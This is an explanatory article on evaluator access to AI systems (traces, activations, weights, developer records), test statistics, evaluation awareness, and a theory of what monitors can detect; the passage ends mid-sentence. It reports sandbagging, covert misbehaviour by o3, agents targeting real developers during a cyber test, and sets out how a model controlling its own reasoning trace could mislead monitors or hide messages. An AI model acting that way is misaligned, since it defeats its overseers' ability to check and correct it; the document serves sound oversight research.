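# Who can see what in AI oversight: evaluators' access to behaviour, reasoning traces, activations, weights and developers' records

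## What can be seen in an AI system, and by whom?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its developer's claims about it are accurate. Customers, academic researchers, government institutes, private evaluators and the developer's own safety staff all do some of this, but they see different things. A chatbot's user sees its replies. An engineer at the company that built it can record the computation that produced those replies, rerun it with parts altered, and look up how the model was trained and what has recently gone wrong with it.

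The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce more text one small piece at a time. Evidence about such a model comes from five sources. Its behaviour is what it writes and does. Its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns any input into an output. Development information is what the developer knows about how it trained, tested, deployed and monitored the model.

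### One request, step by step

*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the weather in Paris and the model can call a weather-lookup tool.

The model receives more text than the user types. The business that built the application usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user may never see) and a description of each tool. The business knows the whole prompt because it wrote most of it, and the developer receives all of it because its servers run the model.

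The software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer uses the model's weights to compute new lists from the old ones. The new lists are the activations. They exist for every token at every layer and change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same from one request to the next. At the end comes one score, a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the model's probability for that token is

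$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the choice favours the top scores. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

A customer typically sees only the sampled tokens. If the model has one chance in a thousand of opening its reply with a particular token, someone who can only sample would need a thousand tries, on average, to see it once, while someone with the log-probabilities ($\log p_i$) can get the probability from a single pass. This is partly why Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend giving evaluators log-probabilities. Logits and probabilities are the last numbers in the chain of activations, but a developer can release them without releasing the rest.

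A reasoning model writes its trace first and its answer afterwards. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* puts the trace's tokens in a separate category, "reasoning tokens", and some models produce more of them between tool calls. The raw, unedited trace normally stays with the developer. Anthropic's customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Both come with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts when the customer sends it back with the next message. No setting returns the raw text, and on several recent models a prompt that tries to get the reasoning written into the answer may be refused. Customers pay for every token of the full trace, so the bill gives them some idea of its length.

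Next the model writes a tool call with the name of the weather tool and the city. The customer's software runs the tool and sends back "20°C, sunny". At this step the customer can know more than the developer. If the tool deletes files instead of looking up the weather, the developer's servers hold the request and whatever reply came back, but the files are deleted on the customer's machine. The model then reads the result and answers that Paris is 20°C and sunny.

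Gradients play no part in any of this and have to be computed separately. A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply, would change if each weight, or each number in the input, changed very slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and evaluators can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail, which is much faster than guessing.

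The customer would not see any development information in the exchange about Paris, such as what data the model learned from, which checkpoint (a saved version from one point in training) gave the answer, or what the developer's own tests had found. Charnock and colleagues sort this material into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. In practice, it is less neatly sorted. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written replies to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. The replies and interviews are testimony, so their value as evidence depends on how far METR could check what the staff told it.

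### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual words for degrees of access come from security and software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied them to AI and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". Their definitions run as follows:

- Black-box access: the evaluator can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
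- Grey-box access: the evaluator also gets limited access to the inner workings, for example some activations, or the probabilities from which the software draws each token.
- White-box access: the evaluator has the full system, including weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data.
- De facto white-box access: the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly, but cannot copy its weights.
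- Outside-the-box access: the evaluator gets information about development and deployment, such as source code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests.

With de facto white-box access, the model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator runs analyses on it remotely. Casper and colleagues class this as a very light shade of grey-box access, but the name is fair because, in their comparison of auditing techniques, it permits everything that full white-box access does except taking a copy of the weights.

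Outside-the-box access is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access. An auditor could read a developer's complete files without being able to prompt the model, or could have the weights without knowing how they were produced. Serious investigations tend to need both kinds of access. After a security incident involving AI agents in 2026, METR set out what independent investigators would require. According to The Decoder, the list included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff.

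These labels are imprecise, and papers define them differently. Casper and colleagues allow fine-tuning only at de facto white-box access and above, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box the raw reasoning trace, checkpoints from the middle of training, and the helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. So two evaluators can both truthfully report "black-box access" when one read the full reasoning trace and tested the helpful-only model, and the other had the commercial product a week before release. A list of the channels each evaluator had would be more cumbersome than a colour label, but it would distinguish these two cases.

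### Looking and changing

The colours also do not clearly distinguish permission to look at a channel (read access) from permission to change it and watch the effect (write access).

Read access to behaviour might mean a file of past conversations. Write access lets the evaluator compose prompts, feed the model a false tool result, or switch off the safety filters around it.

Evaluators can easily read a model's reasoning trace if they have the raw text. They can also write to the trace if they are able to edit the reasoning partway through and let the model continue from the altered version. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an example from a joint project with OpenAI. The researchers removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it was being tested, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell.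 Anthropic's ordinary customers could not repeat this on Claude, because they have to return the trace unmodified, and the server ignores any text they put into an empty trace field.

An evaluator with read access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from them whether, for example, the model is representing a statement as false. Write access lets the evaluator steer the model by strengthening or suppressing a pattern in its activations during a run. Anthropic has steered its own models, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the equivalent.

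A person can change a model's weights without being able to see them. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers do this. Someone with only read access could copy the weights or compute gradients from them without changing the model.

Read access to development information could mean, for example, reading an incident log. Write access is less obvious here, but an evaluator might use it to stage an incident, with the developer's consent, and see whether the company's monitors record it.

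### Who sees what

The table shows the typical situation in 2026 for a model that the developer runs on its own servers and does not publish. "Embedded evaluators" are outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

| Party | Behaviour | Reasoning trace | Activations | Weights | Development information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Released product | Summary at most | No | No | What the developer publishes |
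| Business customers | Own prompts, outputs and tool calls | Summary or nothing | No | No, though some can fine-tune | Mostly what the developer publishes |
| Contracted evaluators | Often before release, for days or weeks | Sometimes raw | Rarely | Rarely | Limited, often impossible to verify |
| Government institutes | Sometimes before release, by agreement | Varies | Varies, not routine | Varies, not routine | Varies |
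| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, some still in training | Raw, if they match risk staff | Depends on terms | Depends on terms | Much of what risk staff see |
| Developer's safety staff | Internal and released models | Raw | Yes | Can compute gradients and fine-tune | Most of it |
| The model itself | Current conversation | Own trace, at least within a turn | Cannot inspect them directly | Cannot inspect them directly | What its training data and prompt contain |

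The middle rows are the least certain. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products, and developers who grant more access do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outside evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) adds that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

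The first row of the table changes almost completely for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, because anyone with enough hardware can record activations, compute gradients and fine-tune. The developer can still keep the training data and incident logs closed. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such model. Anyone who runs it can read its raw trace, which OpenAI's hosted models do not show. Some business customers have also had access to more than a summary of a model's trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, and AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who rent Claude through Amazon's cloud, directs those who want the same from Claude 4 models to their account team.

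The widest access for evaluators on public record is recent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models with raw reasoning traces, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's earlier *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators in that position can follow a model through training and talk to staff. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

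The model has its own row because the text in its context affects what a test can show. That text may not include the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI tells programmers who run gpt-oss to drop the old reasoning trace from later turns once the model has given a final answer. A model asked afterwards why it did something may therefore be reconstructing its reasons from the answer alone.

Evaluators can also be observed. A developer that hosts a test on its own servers may be able to read the questions, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it otherwise would.

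Access matters most for claims that no single transcript could settle, such as "this model does not covertly work against its developer". That claim covers every situation the model might meet, including those in which it has a reason to hide what it is doing. Because such work would be covert, ordinary logs may look clean even if the claim is false. A customer can vouch for little beyond its own sessions.

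METR has come closer than most outsiders to testing a claim of this sort. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. In its study of the four developers, METR judged that the AI agents working there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust. That judgement concerns what such agents could plausibly have done in early 2026, and does not establish whether any model was actually working against its developer.

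## What can behaviour alone show?

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies can still count how often a model behaves in a certain way. Suppose she gives a model 300 tasks in which it could reveal a password, and it never does. She wants to know how often it might reveal one in real use.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model reveals the password on any one task, and suppose that the tasks are independent of each other. The probability of 300 clean results in a row is then $(1-p)^{300}$. If $p$ is 1%, this comes to about 4.9%. So a model that fails one time in a hundred, or more often, would get through all 300 tasks less than one time in twenty, and the evaluator can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ clean runs, she finds the upper limit by solving

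$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. Because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the limit is about $3/n$.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. People who work on drug safety rely on it because a trial may record no cases of a side effect that the drug causes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, advises them to ask how many patients a trial studied, for how long, and how thoroughly it looked for adverse effects. The same questions apply to AI tests. A test that ends after ten steps is weak evidence about a failure that tends to appear after six hours of work. And if the grader (often another language model) detects only half of all leaks, 300 clean results put a 1% upper limit on the rate of leaks it would detect, and so a 2% limit on the rate of all leaks.

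The upper limit on the failure rate is easy to mistake for an estimate of it. A model that never reveals the password will produce 300 clean results, but a model that reveals it on average once in 200 tasks will produce the same results about 22% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and a model that fails at exactly that rate would still fail about ten times a day if it handled ten million requests daily.

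Evaluators can also overcount their evidence. They often run each prompt many times, because the software samples each reply at random. If the 300 runs are really 10 prompts with 30 samples each, and failure depends almost entirely on the prompt, the evaluator has closer to 10 observations than 300. Ten observations with no failures only support an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. The rule also applies to subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of separate limits for patients of different ages. If 30 of the 300 tasks were in Spanish, the upper limit on the failure rate in Spanish is about 10%, however well the model did in English.

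Finally, the 1% applies only to tasks like those in the test. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of real use that resembles nothing in the test. In the worst case the model always fails there, so

$$p_{\text{use}} \le (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and testing shows that $p_{\text{test}}$ is below 1%, the upper limit for real use is about 6%. Millions more clean runs would lower that limit only to 5%.

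### When tests look like tests

Drug trials differ from real use largely in who takes the drug and how they take it, while the tablet's chemistry stays the same. A language model, however, computes its reply from everything in its context, and the context of a test often looks different from that of ordinary work. The system prompt in a test may mention safety, the company may have an obviously invented name, or the password may be in the first file the model opens. If the model's behaviour depends on any of these features, the evaluator will see different behaviour from what customers see.

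The most worrying version of this is evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that someone is testing it. The recognition is verbalised if the model writes in its reasoning trace that the scenario looks artificial, and unverbalised if only its activations suggest it. Replies alone rarely reveal either kind, so evaluators need access to the trace or the internals to measure how common they are. Apollo Research's trace-editing experiment with o3 suggests that the recognition can change behaviour, at least in that model and the scenarios tested.

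Sampling can mislead evaluators even when nobody is being deceptive. This can happen when some visible feature is more common in tests than in use and the model behaves differently when that feature is present. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, using examples that nearly all begin with a safety notice, and the model ends up refusing mainly when it sees such a notice. If evaluators then put the same notice at the top of all 300 test prompts, they will get 300 refusals, but they won't learn how the model responds to a customer who leaves the notice out.

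Evaluators can narrow the gap between tests and real use by varying the wording and format of their tests, or by taking prompts from real conversations. This should work fairly well for ordinary failures, but it works less well for rare, high-stakes situations. For example, a model gets few real chances to switch off its own monitoring in everyday use. An evaluator who wants to know whether it would do so has to invent such a chance, and the model may recognise that the situation is artificial.

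### Why more of the same tests may not help

Even if the evaluator runs so many tests that sampling error no longer matters, she may be unable to say whether the model is aligned, in the sense that it follows the intended norms in every situation, including those she didn't test. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when two different values would produce exactly the same data. For example, someone who is told only the sum of two numbers can't work out what the numbers are, however many times the sum is repeated.

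The argument that alignment is non-identifiable from behaviour has four premises:

- **The evaluation is finite and behavioural.** Out of all possible interactions $\mathcal{H}$, the evaluator sees prompts and replies from a limited part, $\mathcal{H}_E$.
- **Alignment is latent.** It is a fact about how the model would act across all of $\mathcal{H}$, and the evaluator has to infer it from the replies that she sees.
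- **The model can pick up on evaluation.** Something in its context correlates with whether a test is going on, and its behaviour can depend on that signal. The signal may be faint, and the model needs no detailed knowledge of the test.
- **The space of hypotheses is rich enough.** For any hypothesis about the model that the evaluator considers, she must also consider others that predict the same behaviour throughout $\mathcal{H}_E$ and different behaviour elsewhere.

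Let $\theta_1$ be the hypothesis that the model follows its norms everywhere, and $\theta_2$ the hypothesis that it follows them only when the context looks like a test. The richness premise puts $\theta_2$ on the evaluator's list, and the signal gives the model a way of behaving as $\theta_2$ describes. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every data set $D$ that she could collect. Bayes' rule then gives

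$$\frac{P(\theta_2 \mid D)}{P(\theta_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \theta_2)}{P(D \mid \theta_1)} \cdot \frac{P(\theta_2)}{P(\theta_1)} = \frac{P(\theta_2)}{P(\theta_1)}$$

Passing the tests rules out every hypothesis under which the model would have misbehaved in front of the evaluator, and those may be most of the bad ones. But it doesn't change the relative odds of the hypotheses that remain, including these two, because they all predict a pass.

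The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the context held no clue about testing, the model could not recognise tests and behave better in them, and the sampling bounds would also apply to real use. If the evaluator could also record activations, two hypotheses that predict the same replies might still predict different computations.

The argument depends mainly on the richness premise, and a critic could fairly object that this premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. Whether it is reasonable depends on the kind of system. Two points determine a straight line, so someone who knows she is looking at a straight line can rule out every alternative with two measurements. If she is looking at a curve that may bend anywhere, no number of measured points will settle its shape. Language models seem to be closer to the curve. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites work by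 Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless a password appeared in the prompt, and by van der Weij and colleagues, who trained models to approximate a weaker model's profile of abilities. So today's models can learn behaviour that depends on a cue. However, those researchers set out to produce it, so we cannot infer from their results how often ordinary training produces it by accident.

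### What the evaluator cannot tell apart

The argument so far has been about test conditions, but Mahran starts with the grader, whether human or automated. A grader that reads only the final answer to a maths problem cannot distinguish a valid solution from a flawed one that reaches the same number. Setting more problems, or harder ones, will not change that.

Mahran describes any observer by the distinctions it can draw. The observer sorts all possible inputs into classes, called a partition, and cannot tell apart two inputs in the same class. In symbols, observer $A$ has a perception map $P_A$, and inputs $s$ and $s'$ fall into the same class exactly when $P_A(s) = P_A(s')$. A model $B$ is at least as sharp as $A$ if each of $B$'s classes lies inside one of $A$'s, so that $B$ separates every pair of inputs that $A$ separates. Often neither is at least as sharp as the other, because each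 separates some pairs that the other merges. The theory's one axiom is that an output depends on the input only through the class that the observer or model perceives, so a model must give the same reply to any two inputs it cannot tell apart.

Mahran then defines an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that she cannot distinguish from it. Mahran proves that if a model draws fine enough distinctions to pass the echo test, its distinctions are also fine enough for every other test that the evaluator can grade, provided that each question has at least one acceptable reply. So no other test that she can grade would reveal more about which distinctions the model draws.

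Four inputs are enough to see how this works. The evaluator can separate {1, 2} from {3, 4}, but cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. She tests three models, whose replies might look like this:

| Input sent | Replies she accepts | Sharp model posing as her peer | Genuine peer | Model that confuses 2 with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 (fails) |
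| 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The sharp model can tell all four inputs apart, but it works out which of the evaluator's classes each input belongs to and answers as though it could distinguish only those classes. The genuine peer has the same limits as the evaluator. The two give identical replies, so the evaluator cannot tell which is which. Mahran calls this emulation from above.

The model that confuses 2 with 3, by contrast, has to give both the same reply, and no reply is acceptable for both. She will catch it once she has tried both, which Mahran calls detection from below. If she never sends 3, it can pass everything. Its failure also doesn't make it weaker than her overall, because it can tell 1 from 2 and she can't.

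Together, the two cases imply Mahran's one-sided bound. If a model passes at every input, the evaluator learns that it draws at least the distinctions she does, but not an upper limit on how fine its distinctions are.

Suppose a better evaluator, who can tell all four inputs apart, takes over. The posing model and the genuine peer both give her the replies 1, 1, 3, 3. Both fail her stricter echo test at 2 and 4, and she still can't tell which of them could have done better. Mahran proves the general result that no evaluator of behaviour, however capable, can detect exact imitation of a weaker model. A better evaluator can catch a less exact imitation. If the posing model had answered 1 with 1 and 2 with 2, the original evaluator would have noticed nothing, but the new one would know that the model can tell 1 from 2, which a genuine peer cannot.

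A detector of hidden abilities that treats failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment will flag the model that really confuses 2 with 3 and clear the one that is pretending to. Mahran therefore wants tests of such detectors to include genuinely weak models as a control, to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag them.

Asking the model about its abilities adds little. The echo test will refute a false claim that it can tell 2 from 3, but a model that falsely denies this ability can keep behaving as though it lacked it. Even an honest model cannot report everything it misses, because when it cannot distinguish two inputs, it has no sign that they differ.

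A clean result does not prove that a model lacks a capability. The usual explanation is under-elicitation, meaning that the testers may not have prompted the model well enough or given it the right tools. Barnett and Thiergart had already concluded in 2024, in a passage that Mahran quotes, that evaluations can put lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Mahran adds a reason that lies with the evaluator, which is that harder questions and better tools act on the model but do not change what the grader can tell apart. Mahran predicts, but has not tested, that extra work on the model will not improve detection of any concealment that survives it, whereas extra work on the evaluator can.

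### Adding monitors, and channels the model controls

Mahran gives an exact condition for when adding another evaluator helps. Several observers together can separate two inputs if and only if at least one of them can, so a new observer helps only by separating a pair that the others cannot. Their combined partition is the join of their individual partitions. Suppose one observer separates {1, 2} from {3, 4} and a second separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}. Neither can tell all four inputs apart alone, but together they can. A third observer who also separated {1, 2} from {3, 4} would add nothing.

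A new monitor sharpens the evaluation only if it can distinguish two cases that all the existing monitors treat as the same. Five copies of the same AI judge make the same distinctions as one copy, though averaging their votes may still reduce random error, which this part of the theory does not model. Different judges may also help less than their number suggests. Mahran cites Goel and colleagues, who found that frontier models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

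Things become more complicated when the model can write to one of the channels. Let the four inputs now be four situations involving an AI agent and a customer's file:

1. The customer asked for the file's deletion, and the agent deletes it.
2. Nobody asked, and the agent deletes it.
3. Nobody asked, and the agent leaves it alone.
4. The customer asked, and the agent leaves it alone.

A system log that the agent cannot edit records whether the file still exists, which separates situations {1, 2} from {3, 4}. The agent's reasoning trace, if it is honest, shows whether the agent is doing what the customer wants, which separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}. Together, the log and the trace identify which of the four situations holds.

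Suppose the agent is in situation 2 but writes in its trace that it is carrying out the customer's request. The log shows a deletion, which is consistent with a request, so the evaluator concludes that she is looking at situation 1. The agent can mislead her about why the file is gone, because only the trace gives evidence of the reason, but it could not have persuaded her that the file still exists, because the log would have contradicted it. If she also gets a record of the customer's messages, which separates {1, 4} from {2, 3}, then the trace, log and messages together fit none of the four situations, and she knows that something is wrong.

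Mahran proves this in general. A model can pass off one situation as another exactly when every channel outside its control reads the same in both and the channel it controls reads differently. The result assumes that the evaluator checks the channels against each other for contradictions, and that the channels outside the model's control stay accurate whatever the model does. The second assumption may fail for reasoning traces, because the same computation produces the trace and the answer, so a model that alters its trace may also change its answer. That change might expose the deception, or it might make the answer less reliable as evidence.

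On this view, closer study of a channel that the model fully controls is a poor substitute for a channel that it cannot influence. A log that the model cannot write to adds an independent channel, as do readings of its activations to the extent that the model cannot shape them, but asking the model to explain itself in more text does not.

Mahran applies the same reasoning to hidden messages. If a monitor cannot distinguish two outputs, the choice between them could carry information past it. A monitor that reads one output at a time can detect the hidden message only if the message changes how often each class of outputs that look the same to the monitor appears. Some encoding could in principle avoid detection this way, but this does not show that any current model can find one.

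### How much should these results worry an evaluator?

Both arguments concern the worst case. They show that a model could pass every behavioural test and still be different from what it seems, but they don't show that any particular model is like this, or that it would be easy for one to be. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a model has to work out how the weaker one would answer every question the evaluator might ask, including which mistakes it would make. Mahran's theory counts a behaviour as available if any rule would produce it from what the model perceives, whether or not the model can compute that rule. The theorem about undetectable imitation requires an exact copy, but the models that van der Weij and colleagues trained imitated a weaker one only approximately.

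However, a model that imitates a weak model slightly wrong still behaves like some other weak model, so the evaluator needs an idea of how honest weak models behave before she can call the pattern suspicious.

The axioms also describe models much simpler than real systems. Mahran's models remember nothing from one question to the next, while an AI agent may work for hours and keep notes. In the theory, a model either distinguishes two inputs or puts them in the same class, but a real model may partly distinguish them and get them right most of the time. Detection from below is certain only if the evaluator tries both inputs in a confused pair, and the theory does not estimate how many probes she would need to find such a pair.

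Random sampling also weakens detection, but Mahran can quantify by how much. Suppose the model that confuses 2 with 3 picks its reply at random each time. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the reply is acceptable for input 2. The probability that it is acceptable for input 3 is then at most $1-\lambda$, so the model passes both with probability at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is never more than 1/4. If the evaluator sends each input $m$ times, the model passes every time with probability at most $4^{-m}$, which is below one in a thousand when $m = 5$.

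Copying poses a more awkward problem. Under Mahran's definitions, any route by which an input can affect the output counts as perception, so a system that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, even if copying is all it can do. Mahran acknowledges this and says repeatedly that telling inputs apart is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. But language models are generally good at copying text, which suggests that emulation from above is nearly always available to them in principle, that detection from below will seldom apply, and that most of their wrong answers will count as failures of competence, which the theory does not describe. I expect the theory to be more useful for choosing graders and monitors than for measuring what models can do.

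Mahran's paper, from October 2026, is also a single-author preprint with no known peer review. The proofs are short and use standard tools, so a mathematically trained reader can check them in an afternoon, but how well the axioms fit real models is open to dispute.

The most important objection in practice is about priors. Under the equation above, a clean result does not change the odds between a well-behaved model and its test-aware twin, but those odds need not have been even to begin with. If a small model cannot do basic arithmetic, hardly anyone will believe that it is hiding expertise in virology. More generally, an evaluator may have good reason to think that the developer's training method makes a consistent disposition far more likely than one that switches when a test begins. In that case she can be reasonably confident after a clean result, and she need not worry much more than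 scientists in other fields do that a strange alternative fits the data equally well.

That seems right to me, but the confidence then comes from the prior, and further tests whose results fit both hypotheses will not strengthen it. The prior is also harder to defend for a highly capable model whose training data contain a good deal of writing about AI evaluations. An evaluator who relies on it should say so. Mahran makes a similar point about safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to claim that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show that a model lacks some ability rests on the assumption that the model was cooperating with the test.

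### Where behaviour is good evidence

Behaviour is very good evidence that a capability is present. If a model writes a program that does what the evaluator asked for, or a proof that a proof-checking program accepts, it can do that kind of task, whether or not it recognised the test and whatever its aim was. The evaluator still has to rule out that the answer was in the training data, that a person helped, or that the model guessed. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but it will not produce a long working program. Using new tasks and repeating runs can rule out most of these explanations.

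Behaviour can also refute a claim that something never happens. One transcript in which a model lies to its user disproves the claim that it never does. The transcript is weak evidence of how often the model lies, especially if the evaluator went looking for a lie. People who try to provoke failures may discard thousands of prompts before finding one that works, and their success rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The failures they find still matter if the concern is misuse, because an attacker can search too.

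An evaluator can use representative tasks to measure what the model does. If it completes 60 out of 100 new tasks, its success rate on tasks of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. If the model was holding back, it could succeed more often than that.

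## What does reading the reasoning trace add?

When a model fails a task, its reply may not show why. Suppose it gets a chemistry question wrong. It may be unable to answer. It may have treated the question as dangerous and written something vague instead of openly refusing. Or it may have worked out the right answer and deliberately given a wrong one, which evaluators call sandbagging. If the model can't do chemistry, its chemistry poses little risk. If it refused, a user who gets around the refusal may get the answer. If it sandbagged, its scores on other tests are in doubt too.

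An evaluator with the raw reasoning trace can often tell these cases apart. Suppose she reads the traces behind the 40 failures and finds 25 failed attempts, 10 refusals and 5 correct solutions that the model left out of its reply. She then knows that the model can do at least 65 of the tasks, but she learns nothing about its ability from the 10 refusals. The 5 correct solutions are strong evidence of ability, because a model that can't solve a problem rarely writes a full solution by accident. The 25 failed attempts are weaker evidence of inability, because a model that controls what it writes in its trace could write a failed attempt at a task it can do.

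The trace also shows whether the model wrote that it was being tested. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that did so, according to their developers' own reports. Writing this does not always change the test result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in the trace about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for also acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result was supposed to mean. A model that remarks that a task looks artificial, and then does it as it would have done anyway, has shown only verbalized metagaming.

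Traces can also help investigators after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the traces that AISI published. One agent had considered whether its surroundings were real and concluded that GitHub, the code-sharing website, probably was. It still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Investigators could have learned whom the agent targeted from its actions alone, but not that it had first considered whether its surroundings were real. However, the data transfers, not the traces, alerted AISI to the incident.

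### What a summary leaves out

Many outsiders see only a summary of the trace, so they can't distinguish between traces that produce the same summary. For example, "The model compared several options and chose C" could describe an honest comparison, or one in which the model decided halfway through that C was what the graders wanted.

Summaries of reasoning traces probably omit short remarks most often. Suppose a model writes in 10% of its runs that the task looks like a test, usually in one line of a very long trace, and the summariser keeps that line 30% of the time. The evaluator will find the remark in 3% of the summaries, and she can't calculate the true rate unless she knows how often the summariser keeps it. Finding no such remarks in the summaries is also weaker evidence that the model doesn't make them. If she reads 100 summaries and finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound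 of about 3% on the rate in summaries, but the rate in raw traces could still be as high as 10%.

Summarisers can also distort comparisons between models. If one company's summariser keeps remarks about testing and another's drops them, the first company's model will look more aware of tests even if the two models are identical. The same could happen when a company updates its summariser between two versions of a model.

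A developer could fairly easily measure how much information summaries lose by running the same monitor on the raw traces and on their summaries, then publishing both scores. Until developers do this, a summary is good evidence that the trace contained what it mentions, but poor evidence that the trace lacked something it omits. Apollo Research thinks evaluators' minimum access should include the raw trace.

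Researchers also tend to study models whose traces they can read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because GLM exposes its full reasoning. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn how readable the traces of closed models are.

### Measuring what a trace gives away

Researchers call a model monitorable if a monitor, usually another AI model, can work out specific facts about its behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. The trace only has to contain enough for the monitor to work out those facts, so it doesn't have to be a complete account of the model's computation.

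Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests, in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, that other researchers now reuse. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of them to 12 models. In each, the monitor reads the trace and some information about the task, but not the final answer. The tests are of three types:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. The monitor has to say whether the trace reflects the hint's influence.
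- Process tests ask whether the trace reveals the steps needed to solve the task, such as the chain of lemmas in a proof.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict some property of the final response, such as whether it claims a success that never happened.

The usual score combines two rates. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. Specificity, or the true negative rate (TNR), is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies them:

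$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags 90% of runs with misbehaviour and clears 80% of runs without it scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, as does one that flags none, even though the second would be 99% accurate if the model misbehaved in only 1% of runs. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is close to useless.

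The score is easy to misread. For outcome-property tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports the geometric mean, which is the square root of this product, so the same monitor would score 0.85 there. For process tests it reports only sensitivity, so a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score. A monitor with a good score may also still raise many false alarms. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a monitor that correctly clears 80% of the runs without misbehaviour will raise about 200 false alarms for each real case.

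Intervention tests also have a problem of causation. Suppose that a model gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without a hint and in 60% of runs with one. The hint must have caused the answer in at least 40% of the hinted runs, which is two thirds of the runs where that answer appeared. In general, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates without and with the hint, the smallest share of those answers that the hint can have caused is

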